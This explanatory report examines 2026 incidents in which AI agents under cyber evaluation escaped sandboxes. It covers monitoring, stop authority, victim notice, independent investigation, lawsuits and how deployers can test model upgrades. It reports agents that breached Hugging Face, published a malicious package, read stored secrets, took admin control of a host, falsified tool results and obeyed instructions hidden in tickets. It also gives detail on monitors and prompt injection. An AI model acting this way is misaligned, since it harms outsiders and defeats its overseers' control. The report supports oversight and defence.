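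A sealed sandbox makes monitoring much easier because any attempt to connect to an outside address is a violation, which a simple rule can detect without interpreting what the agent is doing. The rule doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so it still works when a model wrongly insists that everything is simulated. With an open connection, the monitor has to judge each site and each action. Dummy credentials provide another simple signal in either setup, because an agent has no legitimate reason to use them. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this general kind.

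Most of the monitors are AI models. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch and restrain their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the US agencies warn against relying on AI systems alone. Irregular considers manual review insufficient but still necessary. Simple network rules help because they cover every run and don't share the weaknesses of an AI model.

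False alarms are the main drawback of monitoring. Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 runs, one of which goes out of scope, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. If the evaluation has to finish in 48 hours, an alarm will arrive roughly every 29 minutes, and a team that spends half an hour on each will fall behind. Ending flagged runs automatically takes much less work, and the tester loses only about 1% of the runs. But those runs probably include some of the model's most inventive legitimate attacks, so the tester should report them separately and not count them as failures to solve the task.

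If a monitor ends runs during training, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour the monitor is meant to stop. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training environments for this reason.

### Authority to stop, and the 30-minute rule

The time for which outsiders remain exposed has three parts:

exposure = time until the alert + time until a decision + time to stop the runs.

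In July, AISI took about three days over the first part and at most an hour over the other two. Its security responded quickly once alerted, so better monitoring would have helped much more than a faster response.

OpenAI was slow to respond at every stage. On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03, but staff didn't begin stopping the evaluation runs until 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets, took over a host machine and created an administrator account, all on OpenAI's own systems. In June, on-call staff had traced an alert to agents misusing the package server but let their run continue.

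OpenAI's new rule reverses that default. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts, such as the violation of a critical security boundary, page them at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas in June uncertainty meant that the run continued. The staff on call in June could hardly have judged their alert false, because they had already confirmed what the agents were doing.

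The rule is still too slow to prevent some kinds of harm. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded did its damage within about an hour. A delay of up to 30 minutes before the page and another 30 before the pause would have allowed much the same damage. The rule also depends on somebody answering the page, and OpenAI is still building tools to end an evaluation when nobody does. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

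When Anthropic's internal classifier detects an aggressive attempt to probe or leave the test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. This will stop more innocent runs than the 30-minute rule, but it seems clearly better for actions that can't be undone, such as publishing software or emailing a stranger. The 30-minute rule is better suited to ambiguous warning signs that take time to interpret, such as unusual traffic between machines.

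Someone also needs the authority to stop a run, and everyone involved should know who that is before it starts. OpenAI is setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and is developing a tool to halt all evaluations of a given type at once. The US agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. That is sensible for restarts, but making staff on duty wait for an executive before stopping a single run would be harmful, so the power to stop a run should sit lower in the organisation than the power to resume it.

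When two companies run a test together, each needs a named person who can end it. Otherwise the evaluator may hesitate to throw away its customer's results, and the developer may not know that anything has gone wrong.

While a tester has paused its evaluations, it learns nothing about new models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and could resume most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, about two months later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that period. But resuming too early is worse, as OpenAI learned when it restarted its cyber evaluations in July while the rebuilt package server was still vulnerable.

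### How the three organisations compare

The published lists of practices cover different things, so an organisation may still use a measure that its list omits. Anthropic's list applies to outside partners as well as to Anthropic itself. OpenAI's describes its own research systems, and AISI's covers the tests it runs on other companies' models.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
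| Internet access | None by default, with exceptions agreed for particular evaluations | None for high-risk work, directly or indirectly, apart from a cached service for some tasks | Staff must justify each decision to grant it |
| Attacks on the sandbox | The tested model tries to escape before the evaluation | Automated attacks, which OpenAI wants to make continuous | No published rule |
| Impossible tasks | Partners confirm that tasks are solvable | Models learn to stop safely | Extra checks that the intended route works |
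| Live monitoring | Follows reasoning, actions and network activity | Reads reasoning and actions in evaluations of models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above | Watches each evaluation as it runs |
| Response to a serious alert | The monitor ends the run and alerts a person | People pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | The system can flag or block the action |

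Anthropic's practices are the most useful to an outside evaluator because they set out what to do before each evaluation. OpenAI has published more on designing a network that stays secure when one part fails, which is the lesson of its own breach. AISI has been less specific, but it clearly states the underlying principle that containment should not depend on the model complying with it.

All three responded mainly to their own failures. An evaluator that works for several developers therefore faces overlapping but different requirements, and a common standard would help. In early August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, credentials and stop conditions with outside testers. It also promised to bring together other developers, evaluators and government institutes to discuss shared practices. Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely,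 with OpenAI participating. Neither the white paper nor a joint industry standard seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The nearest thing to a common standard is guidance from three US government agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting. The practices build on existing cybersecurity frameworks and are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. However, the practices are voluntary and deal mostly with managing incidents. In October, AISI published its view of which technical practices developers most urgently need, and it plans to develop these with industry.

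### The disagreement over internet access

The three organisations have moved towards less internet access, but some evaluators think a complete ban would make tests misleading. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet. The scenario in which its models attacked a real company was meant to measure whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data, and one step was to research the company from outside. A model may fail at such an attack in a test without internet access but succeed when it has a search engine. The developer might then release it with weak safeguards, exposing outsiders to the kind of harm the ban was meant to prevent.

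The argument against connecting a test to the internet is that harm during the test falls on people who never agreed to take part. Speaking about internet-connected tests in general, Canal told Axios that letting a model loose on the internet has a "blast radius", and that a mistake could have a huge effect, perhaps even on people's lives.

AISI's results give a rough idea of the risk. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of its runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one such run in a series of 20 is

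1 − 0.79^20 ≈ 99%.

The true rate is probably lower, since those runs were not independent, but even at 8% a series of 20 runs has about an 81% chance of affecting an outsider. If live monitoring blocks the harmful actions in 95% of the runs that contain them, the chance at the original rate is still about 19%. Newer models may behave better, and clearer instructions should help, but a tester would need evidence of both before relying on them.

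If a model succeeds without the internet, the tester already knows that it is capable of the attack and would learn little more from an open connection. Both Astra models broke into Zero Energy without internet access, which was enough to support OpenAI's highest risk rating. A failure is ambiguous, because the model might have succeeded with better tools. It therefore makes sense to run every test sealed first, and to consider internet access only if the model fails and knowing whether it could succeed online would change a decision about its release or safeguards. This would eliminate a large share of connected runs as models improve, though a test of online research would still need something to search.

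### Simulated services, short lists and individual approval

The safest middle course is to equip the sealed network with copies of the services the agent needs, such as a package registry, a code-hosting site and a mail server. An agent can then upload malicious code or deceive a simulated maintainer without affecting anyone. This seems the best choice for most tests of behaviour. However, the copies are expensive to build and maintain, and they contain only what their builders thought of, so they may miss an unusual route that a model would find on the real internet. A capable model may also notice that the websites have little content and the simulated people are unconvincing, which makes its harmful actions harder to interpret.

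A short list of permitted sites is cheaper and more realistic, but it protects outsiders less than it appears to, because sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub let users publish things and run programs that can affect other people. OpenAI reports that in May, agents in one of its training runs, which had internet access through a controlled service, used login details that other people had left exposed to create material on Hugging Face. They then set up a program there that relayed their requests to other sites. Much of the unsanctioned activity in AISI's test took place on GitHub, which almost any list for a coding or security task would include.

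The list therefore has to restrict what the agent can do as well as where it can go. Letting the agent read only stored copies of pages is safest, because its requests never reach the real site. Live reading without accounts or uploads is riskier, since even a request for a page can carry information out or trigger an action on a badly designed site. OpenAI now limits high-risk work to a cached service where a task needs one, and allows live fetching for other research only case by case. Testers cannot learn from stored pages how a model would use a live target, but these pages cover much of what an attacker looks up, such as documentation and reports of known flaws.

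AISI has adopted individual approval. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and staff must now justify internet access in its cyber ranges. Anthropic sets a more specific condition, and works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. That is a better criterion than whether access would be useful, because access is nearly always useful for getting a realistic result.

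Approvals can outlast the reasons for them, as AISI's original decision to allow open access did. Each approval should therefore name a model and expire when that model changes. The next request should begin with a new sealed run and a new escape trial.

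## Notice, independent investigation and legal responsibility

When an agent gets out of a test and attacks another organisation, the tester usually holds the records of what the agent did. The victim may not know that an AI agent was involved. The tester therefore largely determines how soon the victim finds out and how much anyone else can check.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. Forlini (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity. The next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said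 so publicly.

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, gives a different account, in which OpenAI claims to have realised that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, OpenAI's monitoring did not connect its agents to the attack during the attack itself. The alert of 19 July came six days after the attack ended, while agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped earlier, OpenAI might have taken even longer to make the connection.

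Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records, which it began doing only because of OpenAI's disclosure. AISI contained its case within about an hour of an alert.

| Case | First activity against outsiders | Tester identified it | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | The victim's disclosure and an internal alert |
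| Anthropic, first three incidents | April (the earliest) | Late July | About 3 months | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | A general security alert |

The law firm Lowenstein says Anthropic told the organisations affected by the first three incidents within days of starting its search. Anthropic published its account on 30 July. But a company whose systems an agent entered in April could have gone three months without replacing the credentials the agent took.

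Lowenstein argues that in both developers' cases the affected companies did not identify the activity themselves. This is too strong for Hugging Face, which had contacted the FBI before OpenAI came forward, although it apparently could not tell whose agents were involved. The claim fits Anthropic's cases better, since at least some of the affected organisations learned what had happened only when Anthropic told them. Anthropic had the transcripts, but nobody had searched them for this activity, and Lowenstein argues that logs nobody queries are useful only for reconstructing events afterwards.

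### What a notice plan needs

A tester can write most of a notice plan before the first run. It is hard to know whom to contact, because the victims of an escape are not on the list of targets. But the tester can list the services that an escaped agent is likely to pass through, such as package registries, code-hosting sites and cloud providers, and find a security contact at each. Claude Mythos 5 did not choose the 15 systems that ran its malicious package, and a tester would need time to identify their owners, whereas a registry can remove such a package for everyone at once.

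The tester should notify the owner of an outside system as soon as it has good evidence that an agent reached that system, even if nobody yet knows why. The owner mainly needs to know when this happened, which accounts and data the agent touched, and whether the agent has stopped.

The plan also has to protect the evidence from the agents. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, ran into several problems with the evidence when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. Agents had administrator access to the cluster that hosted their message board by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board's contents until 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions,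 so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing. A tester can avoid most of these problems by sending a time-stamped copy of every action to storage that the agent can't change.

The model is also evidence. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model and barred its own researchers from using it. This was cautious, but it meant that investigators could not re-run the main model involved in the attack, a step Anthropic took after its own incidents. It would be better to take the model out of ordinary use and keep a copy that investigators can run in a sealed environment.

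Developers and evaluators should also be required to tell each other about faults. Irregular's environments exposed outsiders to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so an evaluator that informs only the developer whose run went wrong leaves the other developers at risk. The evaluator should notify every developer that uses the same environment, and a developer that discovers a fault should tell the evaluator at once. Lowenstein advises companies to check whether their contracts require notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment and reach their own. A company that an agent targets by mistake has no such contract, so whether it receives notice depends on the law or the tester's own policy.

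When to publish is harder to settle in advance, because speed and accuracy conflict. Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, then had to retract part of its explanation and add an incident it had missed. Waiting until September would have avoided both corrections but delayed other developers from checking their own tests. A tester can get most of the benefit of both speed and accuracy by publishing early what the agents did and to whom, and reporting the causes later.

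A developer also needs a rule for which incidents to publish. California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to provide details of every incident. The number is hard to interpret without those details, because it could include both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden internal server and one that broke into another organisation. It would be reasonable to publish every case in which an agent entered or changed an outsider's system, delaying only to let the victim make repairs. For incidents that stayed inside the company, regular counts by severity would probably be enough. Anthropic is setting up a regular process of this kind, with criteria for what it reports and when.

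### Six days at OpenAI

The Decoder reported in July that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research agreed to investigate the Hugging Face breach on terms that OpenAI had helped set.

The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they did. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. These three topics matter most to someone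 deciding whether the next model is safe to release.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' earlier activity in training, which began by May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs, so it does not independently confirm that the repairs work.

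Wijk and colleagues were originally going to spend two days on site. For that visit and a second one in early August, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Investigators can use such a selection to reconstruct an attack, but not to work out what share of the agents joined in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back for two more days in mid-August and provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Without duplicates, the two sets came to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the attack.

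Three people could not have read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a transcript of two million tokens (about 1.5 million words) takes 100 hours to read, so 1,300 of that length would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years. The team therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, using about $400,000 worth of free access. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's deceptive action was malicious. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but said they might not have detected it if it had.

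This weakness affects some conclusions more than others. A count of agents or messages is fairly easy to check by other means. An explanation of why hundreds of agents joined the attack depends much more on which passages Sol selected, and Wijk and colleagues warn that the selection may make the agents' reasoning look better than it was. It would have been useful to check part of the analysis with another developer's model.

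### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI could redact anything non-public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning and removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

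Critics argued that this was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions, controlled the data and could refuse to invite the same people after the next incident. Some critics want a law that would let a neutral body investigate serious incidents whether or not the company agrees, as accident investigators do after a plane crash.

The investigators have a reasonable defence. They accepted the free model access but took no payment for the work. OpenAI gave them more data when they asked and let them talk in some depth to nine of its researchers. It did not prevent them from publishing that about 700 of its agents had joined an attack on another company. Without the agreement, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own accounts.

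But Wijk and colleagues disclose that they were wary of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their substantive claims. The disclosure is to their credit, but it also supports the critics' main point, because this kind of pressure can affect a report even when nothing is redacted. It gives little reason to doubt the investigation's figures, but some reason to expect gentler wording than an investigator with a legal right of access would use. A right of access would also remove the problem of scope, which no disclosure about redactions can fix.

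### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers all four of Anthropic's incidents at Irregular and appears considerably broader than METR's arrangement with OpenAI. METR has eight weeks at first, which the two can extend by mutual agreement. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. METR can also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can investigate whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI. Preparing for the agreement led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident before METR had reached any conclusions.

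METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report in the autumn. These reviews are separate from the incident investigation, but they show how much terms can vary between the same developer and investigator. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, that Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expected different terms in future. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) two weeks later. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from that review, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to its findings. METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had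 in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

Investigators seem to need at least the right to disclose redactions if others are supposed to rely on their work. If a developer can veto publication, readers see only the reviews it allowed and can't tell whether it suppressed unfavourable ones.

### Unauthorised access without human intent

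Hacking laws generally target people who knowingly enter a system without permission. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have intended an attack on an outsider, and an AI agent cannot be a defendant. Two California lawsuits against OpenAI approach this problem in different ways.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) sets out LASST's argument. California's computer crime law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. A separate state law, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. LASST concludes that OpenAI is responsible for what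 its agents did. It wants the court to prevent a repeat, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The newer law removes one defence, but LASST presumably still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises LASST's claim that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI's own account gives this some support, since staff had noticed agents misbehaving in May and June, but they did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended. The outcome may therefore depend largely on whether LASST must prove that OpenAI knew the agents were entering Hugging Face's systems, or only that it knowingly ran agents that had escaped before. The ban on the autonomy defence also refers to harm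 to the plaintiff. Because the agents hacked Hugging Face, LASST's right to bring the claim may also be disputed.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. His case relies less on OpenAI's knowledge of one particular attack than on the claim that it knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which he says made the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

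OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Other developers had similar incidents, but OpenAI had restarted its tests after an earlier escape through the same server. If the court accepts foreseeability as the standard, later defendants will have a weaker defense, because every published incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Records of earlier near misses, and of what the developer did about them, would also become important evidence.

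### Liability between developer and evaluator

Neither lawsuit covers who is responsible when one company supplies the model and another supplies the test, as in the incidents at Irregular. A victim could plausibly blame both Irregular and Anthropic, since neither had checked the connection. California's ban on the autonomy defence applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, which on its face seems to cover both developers and evaluators.

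The two companies can divide the cost between themselves by contract. If the evaluator bore all of it, the developer would have less reason to check the environment, and a small evaluator may be unable to pay for a large breach. It makes more sense for each to be responsible for what it controls. The evaluator would be responsible for network isolation and monitoring, and the developer for disclosing which safeguards it has removed and what its model has done in earlier tests. The contract should also name who verifies the isolation before each run, since in 2026 each company could assume that the other had done so.

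### Inquiries in the United States and the European Union

The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in October 2026. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The European Commission's AI Office gained powers on 2 August to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's annual turnover. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. News reports give October as the date of its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found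 the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests concern security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

Formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wants to know whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. Officially, it has only sent requests for information and is still assessing the replies.

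The AI Act exempts research activities, which is the main legal obstacle. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans counter that the incidents could show that the developer failed to assess risks properly during internal research. On that view, the Commission would be enforcing the developer's duty to assess and reduce the risks of its most powerful models, and the escape would be evidence that the developer had neglected that duty.

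The exemption seems strongest for the research models at both companies, particularly OpenAI's, which it never meant to release. It is weaker for models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, because a developer tests those partly to decide whether and how to sell them. A broad reading would leave a large gap in the law's protection, since developers remove safeguards mainly during tests, which is when outsiders are most exposed. But if a narrow reading meant that every failed safety test could lead to a fine, developers might run fewer of the difficult tests that reveal what a new model can do, or keep less detailed records of them. The Commission could reduce that risk by penalising poor containment and late notice, but not a model's misbehaviour inside a sealed environment.

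## What organisations that deploy agents can test themselves

An organisation that deploys an agent has to control it while knowing less about the model than the developer does. The organisation can't see how the developer trained the model or how unreleased versions behaved, and many products show only part of the model's reasoning. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that it can also be hard to tell what an outside supplier's agent infers from conversations or how it stores data.

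Only the deployer knows its own systems, permissions and tasks. IMDA describes a test of whether an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, would reveal data to employees who had no right to see it. The agent answers employees' questions about the business. Testers used seven accounts with different access rights and asked about four areas of the business. For example, they used an account limited to property to ask indirectly about a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. A developer could not have designed this test, because only the company knows which data each employee may see.

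### Why an upgrade is a security change

A control can depend on how a particular model behaves, even if nobody designed it to. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, Zang describes a customer that moved its agent from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The agent's resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads) fell from 94% to 71%, so its failure rate rose almost fivefold. Zang attributes the drop to the newer model following all instructions more literally, including those in the documents it retrieved.

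The figures come from one customer's agent and two old models, so they can't be used to predict the result of another upgrade. Zang also works for Promptfoo, which makes software for such tests. The explanation is still plausible. A model that obeys its user more closely may also obey an attacker more closely, so an improvement in the model can weaken a control.

An upgrade can also change default settings. When Zang wrote, some of Google's Gemini models blocked content of medium risk and above by default, while newer ones blocked nothing unless the customer set a threshold. A company that relied on the default could have lost its filter by changing the model's name in one line of code.

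Approvals given while an agent ran on an old model can also carry over to a new one. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks an engineer before it runs a command, and according to IMDA the approval then remains valid for that project or command. The engineer may have agreed because the old model used the command harmlessly, but the approval still applies when the new model uses it. CodeBuddy reduces the risk by asking again if a later command looks suspicious, but it would still be sensible to clear all standing approvals before an upgrade.

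A developer's test results don't settle how a model will behave in an organisation's own deployment, because the developer tested it in a different harness. A model may resist hidden instructions in a web page that one harness clearly labels as untrusted, then follow the same instructions in a customer's message that another harness pastes directly below the user's request.

IMDA suggests a light review for small changes to a prompt but possibly a full governance review for a new model. A deployer can only follow this suggestion if it knows when the model changes. Zang advises deployers to specify an exact model version rather than the latest. If a supplier doesn't allow this, the deployer should ask for advance notice of changes in its contract. Failing that, it should give the agent only tasks in which a sudden change could do little harm.

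### The controls and the assumptions behind them

The company with the coding agent has repaired its sandbox and monitor since it first compared the two models, and now has to decide whether to switch. Suppose the agent also reads customers' bug reports and asks an engineer before it runs an unfamiliar command. The company begins by listing its controls, what it assumes about each, and how it could test that assumption.

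| Control | Assumption | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | It has no gap that the new model can find | Give the agent tasks that the sandbox obstructs, then tell it to get out |
| Instruction to treat tickets only as information | The agent ignores orders hidden in a ticket | Hide harmless orders in invented tickets |
| Approval of unfamiliar commands | Engineers read each request | Mix harmful requests in with real ones |
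| Monitor | It detects attempts to leave the sandbox | Compare its alerts with what the agent did |

The second control is the weakest, because the agent has to apply it. IMDA recommends blocking a tool outright rather than telling the agent not to use it. The company can't block the tickets, since the agent has to read them to fix the bugs.

### Running both models on the same tasks

The company reuses the copied environment from its first comparison and adds invented customer records. It then runs both models in the same harness on three kinds of task. Ordinary tasks show whether the upgrade is worth having. In blocked tasks, the sandbox blocks one route, but the agent can finish by a permitted one, such as using an older version of a package. Impossible tasks have no permitted solution, so the agent should stop and say so.

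Some of the grading requires judgement. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* notes that automated and human graders may disagree because they see a task and its context differently. The company therefore has two engineers grade a sample of runs separately, without knowing which model produced them.

To test the approval check, engineers answer each model's requests for one working day. They know that testers have planted some harmful requests, but not which ones.

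| Invented results | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bugs fixed correctly, out of 200 | 120 | 156 |
| Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox, out of 1,600 blocked runs | 3 | 96 |
| Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox, out of 400 impossible runs | 5 | 164 |
| Escapes | 0 | 0 |
| Attempts that the monitor missed | 0 | 8 |
| Hidden orders obeyed, out of 200 | 4 | 22 |
| Approval requests in one day | 40 | 180 |
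| Average time to answer a request | 35 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Harmful requests approved, out of 20 | 2 | 9 |

The new model tried to leave the sandbox in 260 runs and never succeeded. Neither model got out in another 100 runs in which it was told to escape. By the rule of three, the 260 failures put the success rate below about 1.2% per attempt. The company's agents meet about 200 obstacles a year. If the new model tries to escape at 13% of them, as it did in testing, it will make 26 attempts a year, and the company should expect at most about 0.3 escapes. The real limit is somewhat higher because many of the runs repeated the same tasks.

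The approval check did much worse, although nobody had changed it. The new model requested approval 4.5 times as often, but the engineers spent less total time on approvals (18 minutes, down from 23), so they can't have read most of the requests properly. IMDA lists short response times and low rejection rates as signs that approvers have stopped paying attention. A deployer can measure both from its existing logs.

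### The decision

The company postpones the switch, even though the new model fixes 30% more bugs. It first changes the approval rule so that commands whose effects stay inside the sandbox no longer need approval. When it repeats the test, requests fall to 25 a day and engineers approve only one of the 20 harmful ones. But the company now relies more on the sandbox, so it has to test again whenever the sandbox changes.

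The company has no good fix for instructions hidden in customers' tickets. An agent that obeys them can't send data out of the sandbox, but it can put a flaw into the company's code that a reviewer might miss. An upgrade doesn't have to cover every task at once, so the company keeps the old model on customers' tickets and uses the new one only for bugs that employees report.

### From read-only access to wider use

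The company should still introduce the new model gradually, because the test copy of its environment may differ from the real one in ways nobody noticed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving agents more access and autonomy in steps and withdrawing both after failures.

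At first, the new model can only read the real code. It writes its proposed repairs to a separate folder while the old model does the actual work. This may reveal, for example, that real log files contain a working password that the testers had overlooked. The sandbox still blocks outside connections, because even with read-only access an agent could leak what it reads.

Next, the new model takes over 5% of the work it is cleared to do. A month without incidents at this stage provides almost no evidence about the controls, so it can't replace the tests in the copy. If the company's agents run 50,000 sessions a year, 5% of four weeks' work is at most about 190 sessions. At 200 obstacles a year, those sessions together would contain fewer than one obstacle on average, and the chance of seeing at least one attempt to leave the sandbox is about 10%.

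The company can still use the month to test its own staff. Lowenstein advises organisations to ask whether they could tell an agent's misconduct from routine automated traffic in their logs, and who reviews the logs and when. To check, the company can have a tester imitate an agent that oversteps its permissions and time how long the security team takes to notice.

The company should also practise going back to the old model. It may have rewritten the system prompt and permissions for the new model, so changing the model's name back may not be enough. The new model may also have left behind notes, altered scripts or scheduled jobs that the old one would use. The company saves the old configuration as a set, switches back during the month and checks that ordinary tasks still work. It also asks the developer how long the old model will remain available.

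Going back to the earlier model limits further damage but can't retrieve leaked data or restore every deleted file, so actions that are hard to undo should need a person's approval at every stage. The company also decides in advance which events will make it go back, such as any escape or use of a planted credential. Otherwise, engineers who have come to like the new model may argue that the first incident was a special case.

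If nothing triggers a return, the company expands the new model's share and keeps testing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It reports that methods for monitoring systems in use are still at an early stage, and that even how often to check them is an open question.

According to IMDA, GovTech, a Singapore government agency, has introduced coding agents in a similar way. It began with two products in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. At first, only its own employees could use the agents, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and attacked its own safeguards to test them. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies and plans to include contractors later. Like the invented company, it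 found constant approval requests a burden, and it let agents run some commands in a sandbox without asking. The account covers the introduction of new tools, not the replacement of one model with another, and has no counts of incidents or attempts. It therefore supports only the claim that the staged approach is workable.

### What official guidance offers deployers

The six agencies' guidance goes furthest on testing controls. The agencies ask operators to assess regularly whether an agent can get past communication barriers, monitors, human approval and input filters, and to use the results to strengthen those controls. They also recommend evaluating agents when their model, tools or access change. But they don't specify how many runs to do or how much worse a new model may perform before an organisation should reject it.

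The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the results of such tests may change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". This is presumably why they also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many coding agents would not meet that condition, because they can change software that customers depend on. A company that uses such an agent is going against the advice, even if it tests the agent carefully.

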